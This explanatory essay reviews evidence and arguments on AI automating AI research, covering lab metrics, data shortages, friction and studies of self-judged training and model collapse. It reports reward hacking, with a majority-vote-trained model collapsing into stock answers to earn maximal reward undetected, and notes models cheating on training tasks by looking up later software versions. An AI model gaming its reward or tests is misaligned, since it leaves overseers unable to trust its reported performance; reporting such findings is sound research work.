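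He expects these problems to slow a software intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. He also thinks progress could still accelerate, because the problems would slow each new generation by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take eight, four and two months. If each takes 50% longer, they take twelve, six and three months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. The acceleration would disappear if the slowdown grew quickly enough. For example, if the improvements took one and a half, three and six times as long, each would take twelve months.

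### Whether routine work is enough

Clark thinks most AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas as important as the Transformer are rare. AI could therefore drive its own development without much creativity, although more slowly than if it had new ideas.

His evidence comes mostly from public tests of the skills involved. On CORE-Bench, which asks a system to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. He also cites METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities by how long the tasks a system can complete would take a skilled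 person. By this measure, the tasks that leading models complete in about half of their attempts grew from roughly 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026.

Clark acknowledges that every test has flaws, and he relies on the overall trend. But the people who built these tests chose the goal and how to score it, so even perfect scores would be weak evidence that AI can choose research directions. Clark thinks AI research requires some creativity, which is why he considers full automation more likely by the end of 2028 than in 2027.

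Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *When AI builds itself*. It argues that progress would accelerate and compound even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people could concentrate on setting directions, a small share of the work, while Claude did the rest. That would support a large speed-up but not an indefinite one, because the steps people still do would limit how fast the whole process could go.

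Anthropic has looked for early signs of research taste in its own records. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful detour, and showed Claude models the work up to that point. Each model proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

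In these moments, the researcher's choice left room for improvement, which favours the models. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models may be real, but the results don't show that Claude could direct the research by itself.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much of their work AI now does. The companies took all of these measurements themselves, and for some they also used their own models to judge the results.

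In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its system for attributing lines has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of that claim in 2025.

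A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

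In an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from such surveys.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is. The results do show a large improvement at one narrow task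 with a clear goal.

Anthropic's broadest measure is an index of the AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI:

- At level 0, AI plays no part.
- At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
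- At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI works without people, from identifying a problem to putting the solution into use.

More than 90% of the measured work was at the collaborative level or above, but none was at level 5, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports. Anthropic built the index using Slack messages and other internal documents, so it may miss work that left little written trace.

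A 26% share does not measure how much faster research has become. If that work took a quarter of the total time, and Claude cut that time to zero and nothing else changed, research would be about a third faster. The gain could be greater, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to supervise it. The share can also rise when Claude takes on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 software fixes in April, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

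OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an "automated AI researcher", which, according to Fortune (2026), would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

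The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but the company is still far from having a system that could run a laboratory.

OpenAI also reports that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, and a long run may produce little of value. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. High-level planning made up a very small share of its coding agents' text. That share could understate AI's influence, because a short plan can direct a lot of work, but OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas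 to pursue.

### Faster work and faster progress

There is much less evidence that AI has substantially increased the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress attributable to AI. This finding matters more for the claim that takeoff has begun than the share of code written by AI or the number of agents, because it concerns the progress that the code and agents are supposed to produce.

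Results on real research work are also disputed. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's chart of such tasks is flat. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. An AI classifier judged those tasks, and the figures exclude uncertain outcomes, so the rise is only moderate evidence of better research.

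Both companies give reasons why faster work might not produce equally fast progress. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and staff have more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to become a greater constraint as other obstacles disappear.

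Davidson expects software progress to speed up significantly only around AI-human parity, so the absence of a sustained doubling is consistent with his view. It suggests that Anthropic had not reached parity. A smaller acceleration could still be under way, and METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

Outsiders may have trouble telling how close a company is to automating AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast this automation, and that nearly all of the evidence depends on incomplete, voluntary disclosures by companies. It warns that an intelligence explosion may therefore be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

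## The views that self-training will stay dependent on people or lose force

Davidson expects data shortages to slow an AI-run takeoff but not stop it. Some researchers consider the problem more serious. They think nobody has recorded most of the information AI would need, so AI systems will have to get it from people and from work in the real world. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, has a separate objection. He accepts that models now help build better models, but he expects friction to keep the gains steady rather than explosive.

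### Skills that nobody has written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy centre GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most work gives them nothing to practise on. The internet holds plenty of writing about how to run a company or negotiate, but very few step-by-step records of people doing either. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed compares training on writing about other kinds of work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

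A common answer is that future AI will need far less data. Reed replies that even a learner a thousand times as efficient gets nothing from an empty dataset. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching a model to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations now lack data in the same way, though he admits he is partly guessing about what data the companies lack.

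AI research also depends on skills such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips inside them, according to Transformer, which interviewed Reed. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described the job aloud and helped whenever the AI got stuck, Reed suspects that gathering enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt at training would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He expects such delays to add several years to a takeoff.

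The recording that Davidson imagines would also take months, so he and Reed disagree less about how long it would take than about whether AI could then learn from it. Davidson assumes that automated researchers will already have found an algorithm that can learn from messy recordings, but Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at inventing new approaches.

Reed's essay is mostly about what would follow the automation of AI research, and in it he says that superhuman ability in other fields would not come soon afterwards. In his interview with Transformer, he added that a lack of data would also slow the automation of AI research itself. Davidson concedes that this could happen, so they disagree more about how AI would spread to other work than about when AI-run research could start.

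### Why simulation may not fill the gap

AI systems could try to make up for missing records by practising in simulations. Sceptics see a catch-22, Transformer explains, because a model can't realistically simulate a messy setting until it understands that setting, which requires data from it.

Tests built on incomplete knowledge can be badly misleading. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

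Reed finds a similar problem in programming. On SWE-bench, a test of coding ability, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI system that used such a test to improve itself could raise its score much faster than its real ability. Reed named his essay after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

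He also makes a more speculative argument, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information, such as how customers will respond to a new product or voters to a candidate, doesn't exist until people act, so even an extremely intelligent simulator would lack it. The argument is most convincing for business and politics, and less so for a field like chip-making, where physics determines much of what works.

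Simulation works for some physical tasks. The robotics company Figure taught its robots to walk by having virtual copies practise in a physics simulator, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. For many other tasks, companies still collect demonstrations from people, and the largest open dataset of robots at work holds only 3,500 hours. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots could gather data while working but need data before they can do useful work.

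### When mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. The process took hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving from one round to the next. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes two delays. Developers have to wait for the failures that the system can learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

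Narayanan and Kapoor expect each industry, and sometimes each organisation, to need its own loop, because much working knowledge is unwritten and companies are reluctant to share private data. Learning more than people already know about medicine or economic policy would probably also require experiments on people. They doubt that societies would let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

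Driving is a better guide to medicine or construction than to AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes computing power rather than endangering people. The history of self-driving cars also reflects the learning methods developers had at the time, so it doesn't show how much driving a more efficient learner would have needed.

### The demand for experts

AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks current methods need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. He explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that training by reward works only if the model already has some chance of success, and demonstrations give it that chance. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and grading rules and explain their reasoning. Data companies even advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word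 files.

People need far less data than AI models do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A training set of 100 trillion tokens is 500,000 times what a person takes in.

Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that size alone can't close the gap. He relies on a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which estimates a language model's prediction error, *L*, as

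*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28.

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. Adding weights shrinks only the middle term. When a developer balances size and data to make the best use of computing power, the middle term is about 0.82 times as large as the last one. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last term could grow to 1.82 times its size without increasing the error. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text, which Patel rounds to ten. The calculation is a strong argument against relying on size alone, but the formula describes current training methods, so a better method remains possible.

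Patel thinks AI can be profitable despite this inefficiency. A company can train a model once, at enormous cost, and use it in billions of sessions, so common office tasks could be worth automating even if AI learns them very slowly. He leaves open whether systems that learn this way could solve the remaining research problems.

A market now supplies the expertise. To teach a model to make slides, a data company might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the grading rules, as ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes. For a newsletter published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and startups that build training environments. Several said the usual price of a task is $200 to $2,000, and one said a high-quality copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. Builders revise their work many times because models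 find ways to cheat. On coding tasks, for example, a model may look up a later version of the software that already contains the answer.

Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits this work. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Designing the tasks takes people who are very good at such attacks, and the number available to hire is limited. For now, he says, a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". He thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current methods to use, though this could change.

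One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the difficult part is managing them and checking their work. This may vary by field, since elite security testers are probably scarcer than people who can file expense reports. Whether the harder part is finding experts or managing them, companies need skilled people to produce good environments and can't increase the supply instantly.

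In an interview with Transformer, Davidson answered that "the market economy will find a way". AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Mercor, which connects experts with AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind AI products, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report that relays The Information's account of a financial document. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts and other contractors. In November, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

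The spending is evidence that AI companies can buy more expert data, but also that their models still need it. The idea that money could buy enough of it within months is still an expectation.

Forecasts of lasting demand are also expectations, often from people who would profit from that demand. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) claims that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI and now develops datasets, expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. His figure is less persuasive than his reason, which is that a recording may show one good way to do a job but not whether the alternatives would have turned out better or worse.

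### Whether better learning would remove the need

Davidson gives the main reply to these arguments, which is that automated researchers would find an efficient learning algorithm that works across fields. His examples are evidence that learning algorithms transfer in this way. There is also some evidence that skills transfer within a trained model, since Absolute Zero's coding exercises improved its mathematics. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says that training by reward already produces some generalisation. He thinks a permanent gap between simulated and real work is possible but unlikely.

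There is much less evidence of transfer to distant fields. Coding and mathematics have a lot in common, and one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that says one engineer spends a week on each of its training environments to fix a single observed failure. He thinks AI companies would have published better examples of broad transfer by now if they had them.

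Human learning is firm evidence that it is possible to learn from little data. Some people object that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so most of the learning must happen within a lifetime. If he is right, AI is further behind people than it seems, but the case that a much more efficient algorithm exists is also stronger.

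The claim that automated researchers would find this algorithm quickly is still only a prediction. Reed doubts they could tell a good algorithm from a bad one without testing it on a varied set of real problems. Davidson thinks widely varied digital tasks, plus a few real ones, would be enough. Neither has experimental evidence on this point.

Forethought also argues that AI research doesn't need ever more data. Better software means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. This is a good answer to the worry that training data can't keep growing exponentially, but it doesn't address Reed's worry about research skills that nobody has recorded.

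### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert's objection would stand even if data were plentiful. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he identifies three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement:

1. The loop is closed, so models can keep improving themselves and producing successors.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so the next models bring bigger improvements than the current ones.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

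Lambert thinks friction undermines all three. In his view, AI becomes central to building AI, but as a company applies more agents and computing power to a problem, a larger share of the effort goes into repetition and waste. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Some of the friction comes from narrow targets. AI agents do well when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's prediction error, but lowering that error doesn't always make the model more useful. Developers of a leading model have to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctoral studies about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, and says it never changed his job. Anthropic's test of speeding up training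 code is weak evidence against his view, because it also had one clear target.

Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of similar models tend to try similar solutions, and people have to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but only some people get more out of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems to have the same problem when they direct other agents. He also cites Amdahl's law, under which the steps that can't run in parallel limit the total speed-up.

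The remaining friction is competition for resources. AI agents now work mostly on local improvements that cost less than $1 million a day. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power for their own experiments, so human leaders will keep deciding which projects to fund. He considers this friction modest but permanent.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel about a similar limit. He said a model can write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times as productive, because the model's weaker judgement slows the rest of the work.

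People who expect a fast takeoff reply that large numbers of AI agents would overcome the friction. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, summarised their reasoning in the same discussion: once an agent is even slightly better at AI research than every human, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and faster chips would speed them all up. No company has yet reported having such an agent. The reasoning also holds only if the copies would do different useful things, which Lambert doubts.

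Existing measurements don't settle the matter. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which fits both Lambert's view and Davidson's. The METR figures that Clark cites have grown much faster than linearly, but they come from tasks with clear goals, where Lambert already expects AI to do well. Lambert's forecast of linear progress is hard to test because he doesn't specify which measure should grow linearly.

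Lambert also doubts that more AI labour will produce new approaches, such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use. If he is right, automated researchers could make current methods much cheaper without finding the efficient learning algorithm that Davidson's argument depends on.

### Questions that divide the views

- Where no program can check the answers, can a model still choose useful practice problems and judge its own work?
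- Does practice in one field improve a model's performance in distant fields, or only in similar ones?
- Can AI systems learn research taste from the records that AI companies have or could soon make?
- Can automated researchers find an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person, and can they test it without wide use in the real world?
- How much real experience would such an algorithm need in each occupation, and how quickly could companies collect it?
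- With a fixed amount of computing power, how much does research output rise as a company adds more agents?
- Do improvements become harder to find faster than AI systems become better at finding them?

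## Can a model learn from its own judgement?

A model can learn from its own judgement if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics and logic puzzles, where they know the true answers and can measure how often the model judges correctly. Training a model on its own judgements improves it, but usually by less than training it on true answers, and most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds.

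In self-play on code and formal mathematics, a program checks the model's answers. Without such a program, the model has to judge its own answers, and training can then reinforce its mistakes along with its successes.

### The generation–verification gap

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Solving a sudoku takes some thought, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage.

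Let *f* be the model that writes answers and *g* the model that scores them. *J*(*f*) is the average quality of *f*'s answers by the true standard, which for questions with one right answer is simply the share it gets right. Each answer then receives a weight, *w*, based on *g*'s score, such as 1 if the score is high enough and 0 if it isn't. The generation–verification gap is the improvement from this filtering:

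gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* after filtering by *g*) − *J*(*f*).

When a model judges itself, *f* and *g* are the same model.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 30 are right. When it checks them, it accepts 80% of the right ones (24) and 20% of the wrong ones (14). Of the 38 accepted answers, 24 are right, or 63%, so the gap between the accepted answers and the full set is 33 percentage points. If the model trains on the accepted answers and learns to reproduce exactly that mixture, its own accuracy rises from 30% to 63%.

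The effect of the next round depends on whether the checker repeats its mistakes. If it makes fresh errors every time, it again accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and accuracy rises to about 87%. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by four, so a third round would bring accuracy to about 96%. But if the checker always accepts the same wrong answers, the model now gives only the kinds of answer that the checker accepts, so a second round filters nothing out and accuracy stays at 63%.

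Errors that change from one check to the next are easy to reduce without training, by asking the checker about the same answer several times and taking the most common verdict. Errors that the checker repeats are much harder to remove, and they set the limit on what the model can teach itself.

A real model won't copy the accepted answers perfectly, so Song and colleagues subtract the copying error from the gap to get the least improvement to expect from a round. They also point out that the model's answers have to vary in quality, because if it gives the same answer every time, the checker has nothing to choose between.

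*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that makes a model favour the answers it already rates most highly. The theory is that a model can have hidden knowledge, meaning that its ratings of answers tend to match their quality, but finding a highly rated answer may take a lot of searching. Training does that search in advance, so the model later gives such answers straight away. In the example, the model had already written the 24 right answers before it got any better at the task, and training made answers like them more common.

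### How quickly the gap closes

Song and colleagues measured the gap by having each model write 128 answers to every question and then judge them. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, even though some of those answers were correct. In larger models, the relative gap, which compares the gain with the remaining room for improvement, grew with the computing power used in pre-training.

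Models of every size showed almost no gap on trivia questions. The 72-billion-weight version of Qwen-2 answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than a percentage point. A model can find a mistake in a calculation by reasoning, but it can't work out who won a particular match if it never learned the result.

More surprisingly, only the largest models could improve at small sudoku puzzles by checking their own grids. This suggests that a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. The 72-billion-weight model solved about 9% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, but the versions with seven billion weights or fewer gained essentially nothing.

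When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. This is what the worked example predicts for a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. Some of the first round's improvement came from the smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better mathematics.

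Combining different ways of checking helped, because each can catch some wrong answers that the others miss. The researchers asked models to label an answer correct or incorrect, to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, or to score the answer out of ten. For the 72-billion-weight model, the best single method produced a gap of 2.5 points, and accepting only answers that passed all three raised it to 3.7.

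Getting better at answering mostly doesn't make a model a better judge, though the gap could stay open if it did. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to solve mathematics problems, then tested them as judges of another model's solutions. Their accuracy as judges changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points. Training the same models only to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points, and made them about as good at solving problems as the models that had practised solving them. Judgement is therefore worth training directly, but this method still needs an outside standard, because the researchers used the true answers to mark the models' verdicts.

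### Self-judged training against true answers

Much of the research on "self-improvement" allows outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to include systems that use teacher models, verifiers and reward models, as long as the loop runs without people. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) excludes all of these. In that study, a model received a set of problems without answers and had to produce everything else itself.

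Their main test was a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. Adding people makes the puzzle harder. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the researchers could compare self-judged training with training on correct answers.

The model writes several solutions to a puzzle and judges each one several times. Solutions it calls correct often enough count as good, those it rejects often enough count as bad, and unclear cases are left out. Training then makes the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones. In a more elaborate version, the model revises a solution it has rejected and, if it accepts the revision, learns from the two as a pair.

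Qi and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two to eight people. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, but in the "easy, then harder" version, the model went on to puzzles with four or five. The self-judged results below are the best from several thresholds for accepting a solution.

| Training | 4B model, all puzzles | 4B model, 6–8 people | 12B model, all puzzles |
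|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% | 47.5% |
| Self-judged, one round | 40.7% | 17.5% | 51.1% |
| Self-judged, with revisions | 42.2% | 17.1% | 52.8% |
| Self-judged, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% | – |
| Self-judged, easy then harder | 44.8% | 20.6% | – |
| True answers, one round | 46.6% | 21.4% | 53.6% |
| True answers, easy then harder | 53.3% | 28.2% | – |

The model with four billion weights (4B) improved a lot without seeing any true answers, and it doubled its score on the hardest puzzles. But training on true answers did better in each like-for-like comparison, by 5.9 points after one round and by 8.5 points when the puzzles got harder. The gains from self-judged training also shrank with each round, from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8. When the researchers followed one self-judged round with a round that used true answers, the score jumped to 53.2%. The model could still learn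 much more from the same kind of puzzle, but its own judgement wasn't good enough to produce that improvement.

With self-judged training, the 12B model scored within a point of what it reached with true answers. This is the best evidence in the study that stronger models may be able to do without an outside checker. However, the comparison is between the most elaborate self-judged method and the simplest use of true answers. With one ordinary round of each, the difference was 2.5 points. Factors other than size also matter. Qwen2.5-7B, from another model family, rose from 17.3% to only 19.4% with self-judged training, compared with 30.6% with true answers.

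The 4B model was a poor judge to begin with. It accepted 26 of 50 right solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones. Filtering by its judgements would multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by only about 1.2, compared with four in the worked example.

Self-judged training helped less when the training problems were open-ended. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 problems from a general collection, which included proofs and science questions that no simple program can mark. Its score rose by 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test and by 2.9 on word problems with tables, and fell slightly on school arithmetic. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one, but they couldn't rule out that the training problems were too different from the tests.

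### Majority votes as a substitute for answers

A model can also judge its work implicitly, by majority vote. It answers the same question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model with seven billion weights answer each mathematics problem 32 times, and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one.

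At first this worked about as well as training on true answers. On two of the three problem sets, the model's peak score on separate tests matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and on all three it was roughly double the model's original score. On the hardest set, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model that trained on true answers kept improving. Performance also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

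After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same stock answer to almost every problem. This was a clear case of reward hacking. It earned the highest possible reward because all the model's attempts agreed, and the training program could not detect it. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping before the collapse, but they identify the right moment with a small set of problems whose true answers are known, so the method still needs a little outside information.

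Other experiments suggest that this is a common outcome. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only a model specialised in mathematics remained stable over long training runs with majority voting. When the model's own confidence was rewarded instead, even the specialised model collapsed after about 200 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder failure, in which the model's reasoning stayed mostly orderly but its final boxed answer was consistent and wrong. Its scores on coding and general knowledge barely changed, whereas those scores also fell after a collapse caused by rewarding confidence.

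It is more surprising that majority voting works at all, because for any one problem it can only reinforce the answer the model already gives most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of this answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the early success by the way a training step combines the lessons from a whole batch of problems into one change to the weights. In their measurements, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a problem came from that problem, and the rest came from the others in the batch. A wrong majority answer therefore does little damage by itself, even to the model's answer to that same problem.

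The harm from errors depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction. Correct answers push partly in a shared direction, so their combined effect grows roughly in proportion to the number of problems in the batch. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of that number. A batch four times as large therefore has about four times the useful effect, but only twice the effect from errors.

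Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true verdicts on a model's answers. When they reversed 30% of the verdicts at random, the average training step still pointed in the right direction but shrank to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its former size. When they reversed the same share by a consistent rule, targeting the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the step no longer pointed in the right direction.

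To a close approximation, a training step based on majority votes still made the right answer more likely on 82% of 76 problems where the majority was wrong. Problems outside the training set also went from a wrong majority answer to a right one about three times as often as chance would explain. So a model can use what it gets right on some problems to correct its answers to others.

This makes the worked example look slightly too pessimistic, because the example treats each kind of answer separately. But scattered errors still do little harm, and shared errors still stop the improvement or reverse it. Giving the same stock answer to every problem is the most widely shared error possible, which fits the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. Wilson and colleagues' result also applies only to individual training steps. Over a full run, the model trained on true answers still finished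 ahead.

### Model collapse

A model can also train on its own text without judging it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on generated data collapse, meaning they lose quality and variety, often starting with the rarest material. Critics of self-training have cited model collapse ever since. But according to *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026), the experiments behind it usually involve small models and unselected text.

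Nakamura and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models, the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, each model wrote a billion tokens of text and then continued its pre-training on them. It wrote some of the text without a prompt and some as continuations of short passages from the original training data.

Performance declined every time. After three rounds, the 7B model's average score on six tests had fallen from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the 13B model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. When the researchers used a billion tokens of real text instead, the 7B model improved and the 13B model's average stayed the same, so the training procedure didn't cause the decline. Lack of variety didn't explain it either, since the scores showed no consistent relation to how varied the text was.

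The researchers also tried keeping only text that was especially predictable, moderately predictable or surprising to the model. None of these filters raised the average score above its starting point. This is a weak test of self-judgement, because the predictability of a sentence doesn't show whether it is true. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains from successful self-training probably come from the selection methods people design. Their experiment is consistent with that, but it didn't include any such method. It does show that a model scores a point or two lower after training on its own unselected text.

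Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a general proof of why this should be so. Suppose a model produces text with distribution *Q*, and its successor, with distribution *R*, learns to predict that text. The successor's average error is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*, *R*).

*H*(*Q*) measures how unpredictable the text is, which training can't change. *D*(*Q*, *R*) measures how far the successor differs from the original, and it is zero only if they are identical. Training therefore pushes the successor towards an exact copy of the original, and nothing in the process favours a better model.

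In practice the copy is also imperfect, because each generation learns from a limited sample. Let *V* be the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation reproduces the frequencies in *N* samples from the last one, *V* is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*N* per generation. With 100 samples, *V* falls by half on average after about 69 generations. With a billion samples, *V* hardly changes, but rare outputs still disappear. An output with a probability of one in ten billion has about a 90% chance of being absent from the first sample, and if it is absent, no later generation can produce it.

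The usual reply is that developers can keep some real data in the training set. Zenil and colleagues cite several studies in which this prevented the damage, and their calculation shows why it can. If a share *α* of each generation's training data comes from a fixed source of real text, the difference between the model and that source is multiplied by 1 − *α* each generation. With 10% real data, about a tenth of the original difference remains after 22 generations.

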